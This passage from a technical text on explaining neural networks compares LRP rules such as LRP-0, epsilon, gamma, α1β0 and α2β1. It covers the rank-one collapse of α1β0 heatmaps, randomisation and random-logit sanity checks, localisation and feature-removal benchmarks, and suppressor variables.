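Adebayo and colleagues didn't run LRP, but they tested gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network. The result depended on how they compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute relevance was still similar. The ranking by signed relevance stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The difference comes from multiplying by the input. A pixel with the value zero gets zero relevance whatever the weights are, and the shapes in a picture remain visible even when each pixel is multiplied by a random number. LRP-0 therefore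 passes the test when signed relevance is compared, although it appears to fail when judged by the outlines.

### Why the class can drop out of an α1β0 map

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to the other LRP rules and gave a mathematical reason why α1β0 fails it. For a given input, one backward step of α1β0 is a matrix multiplication:

$$R^{(l-1)}=Z_l\,R^{(l)},\qquad (Z_l)_{jk}=\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{P_k}$$

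Column $k$ of $Z_l$ lists the shares that neuron $k$ gives to its inputs. Over $n$ layers, the matrices multiply:

$$R^{(0)}=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,R^{(n)}=C\,R^{(n)}$$

Each column of $C$ is the heatmap that one unit of relevance at one upper neuron would produce. None of these matrices has a negative entry, and the theorem relies on this.

**Theorem.** Let $A_1,A_2,\dots$ be non-negative matrices of bounded size, without zero columns, that approach a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

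$$A_1A_2A_3\cdots=c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

Here $c$ is a fixed column vector and $\gamma$ is a vector of scaling factors (unrelated to the gamma rule). Multiplying this matrix by any relevance vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, which is the same heatmap times a number.

For α1β0, that number is the total relevance at the top, which is the logit. This is because the rule conserves relevance, so every column of the product sums to 1 and all the scaling factors are equal. If the collapse were complete, the earlier photograph with nearly equal zebra and elephant logits would get the same heatmap for both animals, except that the zebra's would be 3.6% stronger. A class with a negative logit would get that heatmap with its sign reversed.

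Geometrically, the columns of $Z_1$ are vectors with no negative coordinates, and they span a cone. Each column of $Z_1Z_2$ is a mixture of those vectors with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Each further layer mixes the columns again and narrows the cone, until they all point in almost the same direction.

The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns. The triangle inequality shows that this angle never grows. If it didn't shrink to zero, its cosine would increase by at least a fixed factor infinitely often and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The exception is a limit with zero or orthogonal columns. Orthogonal columns belong to neurons that send relevance to entirely different inputs, so their relevance doesn't mix.

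Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and that the first always passes 70% of its relevance to the first input while the second passes 40%:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares the heatmaps from starting at one upper neuron or the other.

| Layers | Starting at neuron 1 | Starting at neuron 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.84 |
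| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.99999 |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the two maps by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Under α1β0 both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot grow. Under LRP-0 one neuron may send a share of 3 to the first input and the other a share of −2, which multiplies the gap by 3 − (−2) = 5.

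Even with negative entries, the explanation can still depend very little on the class. Suppose that under α2β1 the first neuron has a positive contribution from input 1 and a negative one from input 2, and the second neuron has the reverse, so the columns are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). After three such layers they are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are almost negatives of each other. The product is again close to rank one, and the choice of neuron does little more than set the sign of a single pattern.

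A real network has a limited number of layers, so how fast the cone narrows matters. Dense layers, in which every neuron is connected to every input, mix relevance quickly. A convolution with a 1×1 kernel mixes only the channels at one image position, so the collapse happens separately at each position. Larger kernels overlap and also mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than a dense layer does.

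Sixt and colleagues simulated the process with random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, treating each convolution as 1×1. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product aligned exponentially fast and differed only by rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the alignment only slightly. When the simulation included negative entries with a weight of β, the columns still aligned for β below 4, so they added the unusual setting α5β4 to their experiments.

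### Tests on trained networks

The experiments used a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. All results come from 200 validation images.

The *random-logit test* keeps the network unchanged and compares the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Methods whose matrices collapse scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.000371 in L1 norm.

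The randomisation test separated the methods into the same two groups. On VGG-16, the collapsing methods still produced similar maps after some of the convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the α1β0 map, as expected when a random logit is negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each map with both the original and its inverse and kept the higher score. They also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised.

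*Cosine similarity convergence* measures the collapse directly. It replaces the relevance at some upper layer with two vectors of random numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, propagates both downwards and compares their directions at each layer:

$$s=\frac{(Cv_1)^\top(Cv_2)}{\lVert Cv_1\rVert\,\lVert Cv_2\rVert}$$

If $C$ has rank one, both vectors end up on the same line. The experiment used five random vectors per image and covered 1,000 backward paths.

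| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | No convergence |
| α1β0 | Among the fastest to converge; median above 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network |
| α2β1 | Converges to at least 0.99 |
| α5β4 | Weaker convergence on VGG-16, considerable convergence on ResNet-50 |
| Composite: LRP-0 in dense layers, α1β0 or α2β1 in convolutional layers | No convergence in the dense layers of VGG-16, then convergence in the convolutional layers; global convergence on ResNet-50 |

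So α2β1, the usual way to allow negative relevance, doesn't prevent the collapse. Larger values of alpha and beta can prevent it, but Sixt and colleagues report that the maps then become noisy. This is the same trade-off as before, since the absolute relevance under α5β4 can grow ninefold at each layer.

Randomizing the dense layers of VGG-16 did change the heatmaps from composites, but mostly in how strongly each region lit up. Suppose the collapse is complete within each of two regions, so that relevance is always split (0.6, 0.4) in the first and (0.3, 0.7) in the second. If the dense layers send relevances of 5 and −2 to the regions for "dog", the map is 3, 2, −0.6 and −1.4. If they send −1 and 4 for "cat", it is −0.6, −0.4, 1.2 and 2.8. The class changes only the sign and strength of each region, because the lower layers fix the pattern within it. Such a map can distinguish a dog from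 a cat sitting next to it, but it can't show which details of the dog's face mattered for one breed rather than another.

ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7×7 grid. A few 3×3 kernels are enough to mix relevance across the whole grid, so the collapse is global even with a composite, which applies different rules to different layers.

DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, was the only modified backpropagation method to pass every test. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but relevance switches from one to the other when it crosses a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT failed too. This is good evidence that the exchange had preserved the class information. It also counts against Gu and colleagues, who had attributed the similarity of α1β0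 maps to missing ReLU masks and the treatment of pooling layers.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because most images in the commonly used datasets show a single object. A map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

### What a similarity score can't measure

The main reply to the randomisation test is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), by Binder, Weber and colleagues, a group that includes several of LRP's developers. It first compares that test with one that replaces the 30 most relevant patches of each picture with blurred copies and records how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better on this second test than the gradient and gradient times input, but the randomisation test ranks these methods the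 other way round.

Part of their explanation is that noise lowers similarity scores. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the patches are uncorrelated, the factor is close to zero. A heatmap made of random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect result, though it explains nothing. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared error between rescaled maps, where uncorrelated maps with means near zero score about 2. Some gradient methods came close to that value.

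LRP-0 has an advantage in this test because shattered gradients resemble noise, not because it explains the class better. The same applies to its lower similarity in the random-logit test. A low similarity score shows that the map changed, but the change may be useless to a reader.

They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers of a network are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers don't respond to grass, the upper layers can't use it, whether they are trained or random. In one experiment they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest with five seeds, and computed the maps using a composite based on the gamma rule. A lake's surface and the grass stayed irrelevant every time, while the outlines of a fish and a flagstick kept positive or negative relevance.

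Strong activations are also likely to stay important. Suppose that every activation in a set $L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in a set $S$, and that a neuron with random, normally distributed weights receives both. If the combined contribution of $L$ is positive, the probability that $S$ contributes at least as much is no higher than

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

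With sets of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%, and it rises to only about 6% when $S$ has four times as many members. The regions that excite the lower layers most will therefore tend to dominate the map after randomisation. The result covers one neuron, and the evidence that it extends to whole networks comes from the experiments.

Residual networks preserve even more when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map also stayed almost the same. The relevance that passed through the randomised layer changed a great deal, but most of the relevance bypassed it and hardly changed. Because the network was still doing much the same thing, a completely different map would have misdescribed it.

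Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They conclude that the test can only show whether randomisation has an effect, and shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. This is convincing, but it doesn't justify a map that hardly changes when the predictions change completely, and it isn't an argument against the rank-one theorem.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* offers another reason for the low sensitivity of the alpha-beta rule, based on its result that the range of possible relevances doesn't depend on the size of the weights. However, a limit on how large relevances can become doesn't make two maps similar. Randomising a layer also changes its weights relative to one another, which alters the shares of relevance.

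### Maps that resemble the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, look for a single cause behind the behaviour of α1β0, guided backpropagation and similar methods. These methods all discard negative terms during the backward pass. According to Zheng and colleagues, this makes the result align with the input, even in a network with random weights.

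For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and eight neurons whose weight vectors point in directions 45° apart, and the input points at 22.5°. The ReLU switches off the four neurons that point away from the input, leaving those at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°. Adding the remaining weight vectors with equal positive coefficients gives a vector at exactly 22.5°, the direction of the input. If the signs alternate, as they might in a gradient, the sum is perpendicular to the input. Zheng and colleagues prove that alignment becomes nearly exact for one hidden layer with many neurons whose random weights favour no direction. They also prove that, for neurons with orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, alignment at one layer improves alignment at the layer below.

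On VGG-16, heatmaps aligned more closely with the picture as more layers used such a rule, and the alignment was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. In the trained network, the leaves and branches around a bird disappeared from the map while the bird's edges remained. The map therefore reflects training, at least in which parts of the picture remain visible. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues interpret the map as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel.

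The theory fits α1β0 less well than it fits guided backpropagation. The proof drops the rule's normalisation because users rescale heatmaps before viewing them. But α1β0 multiplies each neuron's signal by that neuron's ratio $z_k/P_k$, and rescaling the finished map can't undo a factor that differs between neurons.

They also tested their account against the two earlier ones. To test the rank-one theorem, they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, for example keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a linear layer. The maps lost much of their content, whereas a complete collapse below those layers would have left them unchanged. This is evidence that the collapse in VGG-16 is incomplete, but Sixt and colleagues had already said that convolutions collapse mainly within each position. Removing nearly all the connections can also stop relevance from reaching whole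 regions, and can create the zero and orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes.

To test the role of strong activations, they started the backward pass from either the top 10% of a layer's activations or the bottom 10% of its positive activations. The two maps differed clearly when the pass started in a low layer, but the difference vanished when it started higher up. Large activations therefore can't be the whole reason why maps stay the same. For α1β0, the rank-one theorem also predicts this result, because after enough layers it makes no difference which neurons the relevance started from. The theorem explains why only one pattern survives, and the alignment account describes what that pattern looks like.

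### How far the criticism of α1β0 holds

For α1β0, the algebraic collapse follows from non-negative shares, and the random-logit and cosine tests confirmed it in trained networks without changing any weights. Objections to randomising a network therefore don't apply to those results. Binder and colleagues also argue that two classes share the same lower layers, so grass that those layers ignore should be blank in both maps. This argument does apply, but it can't explain why the maps also match nearly everywhere else.

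Whether a map that fails the randomisation test is unfaithful depends on what the map is supposed to explain. A map made with α1β0 in every layer shows little about why the network chose one class over another, but it can still show which parts of the picture reached the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues allow that this may be enough in some applications, such as brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and the data contain little conflicting evidence.

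The collapse also makes the signed difference between classes, recommended earlier for uncertain predictions, less useful. If α1β0 had collapsed completely, "zebra minus elephant" would be the common heatmap scaled by the small gap between the logits, with no negative relevance. Contrastive LRP makes differences visible by rescaling the two maps before subtracting them, which magnifies the remaining class information. Using LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the upper layers preserves more of that information.

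One extra backward pass from a different class shows whether a particular network and composite have this problem. If the two heatmaps differ after rescaling, a feature-removal test is still necessary to determine whether the difference is evidence or noise.

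## Whether relevance lands on the features that matter

No one knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so experimenters test heatmaps indirectly. Some check whether relevance falls on the object that the class names. Others remove the most relevant pixels and record how far the class score drops, or build an artificial task in which they choose which features matter. These tests often rank the LRP rules differently, partly because they use different definitions of a relevant feature.

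### Relevance inside the object's box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around each object. They measured how much of a heatmap's positive relevance lies inside the box:

$$\mu=\frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}},\qquad \mu_w=\mu\cdot\frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the positive relevance inside the box, $R_{\text{tot}}$ is the positive relevance in the whole picture, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the picture. If a box covers 20% of the picture and contains 60% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and the size-weighted score $\mu_w$ is 3. A map that spreads relevance evenly has a $\mu_w$ of 1 for any box. The highest possible $\mu_w$ is 5 for this box but only 1.25 for a box that covers 80% of the picture, so small objects have the most influence on the average.

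The localisation score is meaningful only if the network relies on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced the pixels either inside or outside the box with average values from the training set. On average, for the same covered area, hiding the object lowered the network's score for the true class more than hiding the background did, especially for small objects. This did not hold for every picture. A correct explanation of the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would get a poor localisation score.

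They ran the comparison on two collections. Pascal VOC has 20 object categories, and its photographs often show several at once. They used CaffeNet on about 10,000 of these pictures and made a separate heatmap for each class present, about 15,000 in all. For ImageNet, they used the deeper VGG-16 on 50,000 pictures, each labelled with one class. The composites in the table use LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a small epsilon in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and some also use the flat rule at the input.

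| Rule | VOC, $\mu_w$ | VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α2β1 and flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α1β0 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α1β0 and flat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α2β1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| α2β1 in every layer | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
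| α1β0 in every layer | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The epsilon rule has no row because its results were identical to those of LRP-0.

The composite with α2β1 and the flat rule has the best size-weighted score on both collections. Among the rules applied to every layer, LRP-0 comes first on Pascal VOC and last on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. The first is that VGG-16, the network used on ImageNet, has 21 layers by their count, while CaffeNet, used on Pascal VOC, has 13, so shattered gradients harm LRP-0 more on ImageNet. The second is that the alpha-beta rule tends to highlight every object in a picture. This lowers its score a lot on Pascal VOC, where a heatmap for "dog" loses points for relevance on the cat, but very little on ImageNet, where each picture shows one class. Both explanations fit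 what other experiments have found about these rules. But the network and the collection changed together, so the results don't show how much each reason contributes. Separating them would have required testing both networks on the same pictures.

The advantage of composites on ImageNet comes mostly from small objects. Without the size weighting, α2β1 in every layer scores 0.706, higher than three of the four composites. For boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, the best composite scores 0.397, compared with 0.332 for uniform α2β1. When an object fills more than half of the image, the methods are hard to tell apart because almost any map puts most of its relevance inside the box.

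The flat rule improves the α2β1 composite on both collections but not the α1β0 composite, which it makes slightly worse on Pascal VOC. A likely reason is that α2β1 at the input layer gives neighbouring pixels a mix of positive and negative relevance, including background pixels, and the score counts all the positive relevance. The flat rule gives every message from a neuron the same sign, which removes this source of speckle.

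A later version of the paper labels two ImageNet rows as uniform α2β1, with scores of 1.797 and 1.702. In the 2019 version, as in the table above, the row with 1.797 is the α2β1 composite without the flat rule. Taking 1.797 as the uniform rule's score would make that rule look clearly better than both α1β0 composites, when it roughly ties with them.

Because the score leaves out negative relevance, a map can score high even when most of its net relevance is outside the box. Suppose a map has 10 units of positive and 9 units of negative relevance inside the box, and 2 positive units outside it. Its $\mu$ is 10/12, or 0.83, although the net relevance of the box is 1, half that of the background. This matters most for LRP-0 and α2β1, which produce large amounts of both positive and negative relevance.

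### Removing the most relevant features

Pixel-flipping, the usual test of selectivity, doesn't need boxes or any assumption about where the evidence lies. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, use a version called region perturbation, which replaces whole patches. They summarise the result as the average drop over $L$ removal steps:

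$$\text{AoPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ removals, and AoPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the class scores are 10, 6, 3 and 2, the drops from the first score are 0, 4, 7 and 8, which average 4.75. Another heatmap might lead to the same removals in a different order, with scores of 10, 9, 7 and 2. Its average drop is 3, so it ranked the features less well.

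The value that replaces a removed feature affects which rule wins. A linear model with weights $w_i$ makes this easy to see, because replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i-r_i)$$

If the experimenter replaces a feature with zero, the score drops by the feature's contribution, which is also its relevance under LRP-0, so no other ranking can produce a steeper curve. With a different replacement, another ranking can produce a steeper one. Suppose two features have weights 2 and 3 and values 3 and 2.5, so that they contribute $2\times3=6$ and $3\times2.5=7.5$, and their averages over the dataset are 0 and 2. LRP-0 ranks the second feature first, but replacing the first feature with its average lowers the score by 6, while replacing the second lowers it by only 1.5.

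For pictures, common replacements are black, the average colour and a blurred copy of the region. Painting a region black has no effect if it is already black, so this can't detect evidence from empty space, such as the open top of a handwritten "4". Flipping the sign of each pixel, as Bach and colleagues did, detects that evidence because it turns the empty space into a stroke. Every replacement also produces pictures unlike those the network was trained on, so a score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because it has lost evidence.

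Some networks have the opposite problem and hardly react to removal. Pahde and colleagues also tried a test that replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the relevance of each set with the change in the output. On two EfficientNets, almost every rule scored at or near zero. They found that the replacements barely changed the output, so the test couldn't distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones. For Pascal VOC, they had to use larger replacements to get more meaningful scores.

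### Removal curves for beta and gamma

The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* contains removal curves for ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. A lower curve is better, and the curves get worse if beta is too high or gamma is too low.

Both mistakes make a neuron send out large positive and negative messages that nearly cancel, and they also slow the convergence of averaged heatmaps. The removal curves add evidence that the resulting maps are worse at identifying important regions as well as noisier. For a picture of a tricycle explained on Swin-V2-Tiny, the supplement shows γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as suitable. This agrees with the condition $\gamma>(N/P)^2$ from the same work, which γ = 10 satisfies only at neurons whose negative contributions are less than about 3.2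 times their positive ones. The curves compare suitable settings with deliberately extreme ones, so they show which direction is harmful but don't identify the best value.

### A search over gamma

Pahde and colleagues searched for good values of gamma on VGG-13, which has ten convolutional layers. They divided its layers into four groups: convolutions 1–3, convolutions 4–7, convolutions 8–10 and the dense layers. Each group could have a gamma of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, which gives $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations. They tried each combination on the original network and on an equivalent version with the batch-normalisation layers merged into neighbouring layers, for 2,592 settings in all.

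No combination was best on every measure. High gamma values in the lowest convolutions helped with removal, localisation and the sparseness of the map. For a neuron without a positive bias, γ = 10 keeps the effective alpha below 1.1, so the rule that did well near the pixels was very close to α1β0. Only the gamma of the lowest layers affected how much a map changed under small changes to the input. The similarity between maps for different classes depended mostly on the dense layers.

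This is good evidence for treating the top and bottom of a network differently, because it comes from varying one rule under controlled conditions. Noise depends mostly on the rule used near the input, and class information depends mostly on the rule used near the output. However, the search's published curves show the effect of one group averaged over all settings of the other three, which would hide any combination that works only as a whole. The search also tried no gamma above 10, which was too low for Swin-V2-Tiny, so its results may not carry over to transformers.

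### Questions about artificial scenes

Both localisation and removal depend on what a trained network uses, whereas an artificial task gives the experimenter more control. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that Arras, Osman and Samek published in 2022, contains 10,000 computer-generated pictures of objects that differ in shape, size, colour and material. It has about 40,000 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 complex ones about relations between objects. The network chooses among 28 answers. For each question, the benchmark marks the exact pixels of the objects needed to answer it.

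CLEVR-XAI avoids one weakness of ImageNet, where most objects are near the centre and a map that always highlights the centre would do fairly well. Two CLEVR-XAI questions about the same picture can have different target objects, so a good map has to change with the question.

Pahde and colleagues compared α1β0 in every layer with a variant that uses the z-B rule at the pixels. They ran both on a Relation Network, which combines an image encoder with a question encoder. Mass accuracy in the table is the share of relevance inside the marked pixels. Rank accuracy is the share of the k most relevant pixels that lie inside the marked area, where k is the number of marked pixels.

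| Questions | Rule | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | α1β0 in every layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Simple | α1β0, z-B at the pixels | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Complex | α1β0 in every layer | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Complex | α1β0, z-B at the pixels | 0.86 | 0.63 |

These results are for the network with merged batch normalisation. The z-B rule helps on both kinds of question, which fits the fact that α1β0 assumes inputs are never negative. But without merging, plain α1β0 did better on the complex questions, with mass accuracy of 0.82 against 0.79 and rank accuracy of 0.66 against 0.54.

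The maps for two different answers to the same question were nearly identical, with similarity scores of 0.98 to 1.00, but they mostly highlighted the right object. Both results are possible because the question enters the network in the forward pass and changes which neurons are active. An α1β0 map can therefore show which object the network used, but not why it answered "red" rather than "blue".

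The benchmark provides less evidence about negative relevance, because Pahde and colleagues dropped the negative values. They then squared the positive relevance of each colour channel and added up the squares to get one number per pixel. A pixel with three times the relevance of another therefore gets nine times the weight, so a few strong pixels can dominate the mass accuracy. They also tested neither the epsilon rule nor α2β1 on these questions, so the results can't settle the choice between epsilon and alpha-beta.

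### Graphs with planted signals

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, directly compared the epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and α1β0 rules on small artificial graphs whose nodes and links imitate genes and their interactions. Each node has one number. The neural network has three layers, each of which updates a node from its own value and the sum of its neighbours' values. It then averages over all the nodes to classify the graph.

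Higgins and colleagues planted four kinds of signal:

- *Needle*: one node out of eight determines the label.
- *Hub*: a central node and its neighbours determine it, and the neighbours have the stronger values.
- *Pathway*: the label depends on the average of five connected nodes out of twelve.
- *Cascade*: five nodes out of twelve form a chain, with weights that rise from 0.5 to 1.5.

The other nodes contain only random noise. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of test graphs in which the most relevant node was a signal node. The second is the share of absolute relevance on signal nodes.

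| Signal | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.60, 0.84 | 0.64, 0.59 |
| Pathway | 1.00, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.91 | 0.60, 0.68 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| Cascade | 1.00, 0.87 | 1.00, 0.88 | 0.62, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.56 |
| Needle | 0.27, 0.16 | 0.33, 0.22 | 0.33, 0.21 | 0.27, 0.23 |

The epsilon and gamma rules found the hub, pathway and cascade signals almost perfectly. The α1β0 rule did little better than chance. A node picked at random would be a signal node in 42% of the pathway and cascade graphs.

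A large part of this gap probably comes from the input layer. In half of the graphs, the signal consists of strongly negative values. The α1β0 formula that Higgins and colleagues used sets negative inputs to zero, so those nodes can't receive relevance however important they are. If the rule succeeded in nearly every graph with a positive signal and failed in most of the others, its hit rate would be a little above one half, as it was. Using the w-squared rule at the input layer would avoid the problem, because it ignores the sign of the input. The comparison therefore shows that α1β0 fails on signed inputs, but it is weaker evidence about the rule in hidden layers, where activations are never negative.

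In the hub graphs, the alpha-beta rule found the right nodes but often gave them the wrong sign, as in the small two-input network discussed earlier. Signal nodes received 84% of the absolute relevance but only 59% of the positive relevance. Much of their relevance must therefore have been negative, although they all supported the correct label. The paper doesn't give the values of alpha and beta, so it's unclear whether a smaller beta would have helped.

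The network is a more likely cause of the poor needle results than the four rules. It classified only 80% of the needle graphs correctly, so it may not have learned to rely on the one node that mattered. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a network learned the needle task with perfect accuracy, and the epsilon rule ranked the correct node first in 70% of graphs and gave it 65% of the absolute relevance. A planted signal is a fair test of an explanation only if the network actually uses it. The smaller differences in the needle row mean little, because the hit rates are multiples of 1/45, so 0.27 and 0.33 differ by only three graphs.

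The epsilon rule's success on these graphs matches the result for CaffeNet. A network with three hidden layers has little gradient shattering, so α1β0 has less noise to suppress and mostly loses information by ignoring negative contributions.

### Suppressor variables

In the artificial graphs, each feature either determines the label or is irrelevant noise. Real data also contain suppressor variables, which help a model even though they have no association with the target. Suppose one microphone records a voice $s$ plus background noise $d$, a second records only the noise, and a model has to estimate the loudness of the voice:

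$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad f=x_1-x_2=s$$

If the noise is independent of the voice, $x_2$ alone reveals nothing about $s$. But the model needs it to cancel the noise in $x_1$. With $s=1$ and $d=3$, the rules give:

| Rule | Relevance of $x_1=4$ | Relevance of $x_2=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 3.64 | −2.73 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| α2β1 | 2 | −1 |
| α1β0 | 1 | 0 |

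The relevance of −3 under LRP-0 correctly describes the model, since removing $x_2$ would raise the output from 1 to 4. But a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a high $x_2$ indicates a quiet voice. This is another reason to be cautious with negative relevance, which can mark either evidence against a prediction or a correction for something unrelated to the prediction.

α1β0 seems to handle the suppressor well, but only because its weight is negative. Suppose the noise enters the first recording with the opposite sign, so that $x_1=s-d$ and the model computes $x_1+x_2$. With $s=4$ and $d=1$, the contributions are 3 and 1. LRP-0, gamma and α1β0 all give $x_2$ a quarter of the relevance, although it is still unrelated to the voice.

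No choice of alpha, beta, gamma or epsilon can fix this in general. LRP uses the weights and the activations for one input, and whether a feature is a suppressor depends on how it varies with the target across the whole dataset. Kindermans and colleagues propose estimating the direction of the signal from training data, which addresses the problem. In both versions of the example, only $x_1$ varies with the voice, so their approach would give $x_1$ all the relevance.

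In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, a later version of that method, PatternAttribution, scored 1.591, slightly below uniform α1β0 at 1.609. This is weak evidence against PatternAttribution, because object boxes can't identify suppressors. For example, a network might use the brightness of the background to correct for lighting. Relevance on that background lowers the localisation score even if it describes the model correctly, while relevance on a suppressor inside the box raises the score.

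Removal tests and tests based on association with the target are therefore designed in ways that conflict here, because a heatmap that gives the suppressor a large relevance scores well on the first and badly on the second. Such a heatmap helps someone debugging the model, who needs to know that the model depends on the second microphone, but it would mislead a scientist looking for variables linked to a disease.

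### The same heatmaps under different tests

Pahde and colleagues scored the same sets of heatmaps on several measures, which shows where the tests disagree. The table gives their results for VGG-16 with merged batch normalisation. Both composites use the epsilon rule in the dense layers. Class similarity is the score from the random-logit test, so lower is better.

| Pictures | Rule | Removal (AoPC) | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Class similarity |
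|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | α1β0 in every layer | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | Composite, α1β0 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | Composite, α2β1 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Pascal VOC | α1β0 in every layer | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Pascal VOC | Composite, α1β0 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Pascal VOC | Composite, α2β1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Removal and mass accuracy both favour the composites over uniform α1β0, and the gap in mass accuracy between the two α1β0 rows is wider on Pascal VOC. These results agree with Kohlbrenner and colleagues. The two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone because removal doesn't depend on where annotators marked the object.

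On ImageNet, however, uniform α1β0 matches the best rank accuracy even though its maps are the same for every class. This supports Sixt and colleagues' suggestion that single-object images hide the rank-one problem.

The two localisation measures also give conflicting results for α2β1, which has the highest mass accuracy but, on ImageNet, the lowest rank accuracy. Its maps are much sparser than the others. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and a map puts 95% of its relevance on 20 of them. The mass accuracy is at least 0.95, but the rank accuracy depends largely on which 80 pixels rank next, and those have almost no relevance. If the network's prediction depends only on the first 20 pixels, a low rank accuracy isn't a fault of the map.

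The α2β1 composite does worse on other architectures. On EfficientNet-B0, its ImageNet removal score was 0.20, compared with 0.27 for uniform α1β0 and 0.30 for the α1β0 composite. Pahde and colleagues call it suboptimal for EfficientNets, and the removal curves for high beta on EfficientNet-V2-S are consistent with this. A beta of 1 in the convolutional layers may thus be harmless or helpful in VGG-16 but harmful in other architectures.

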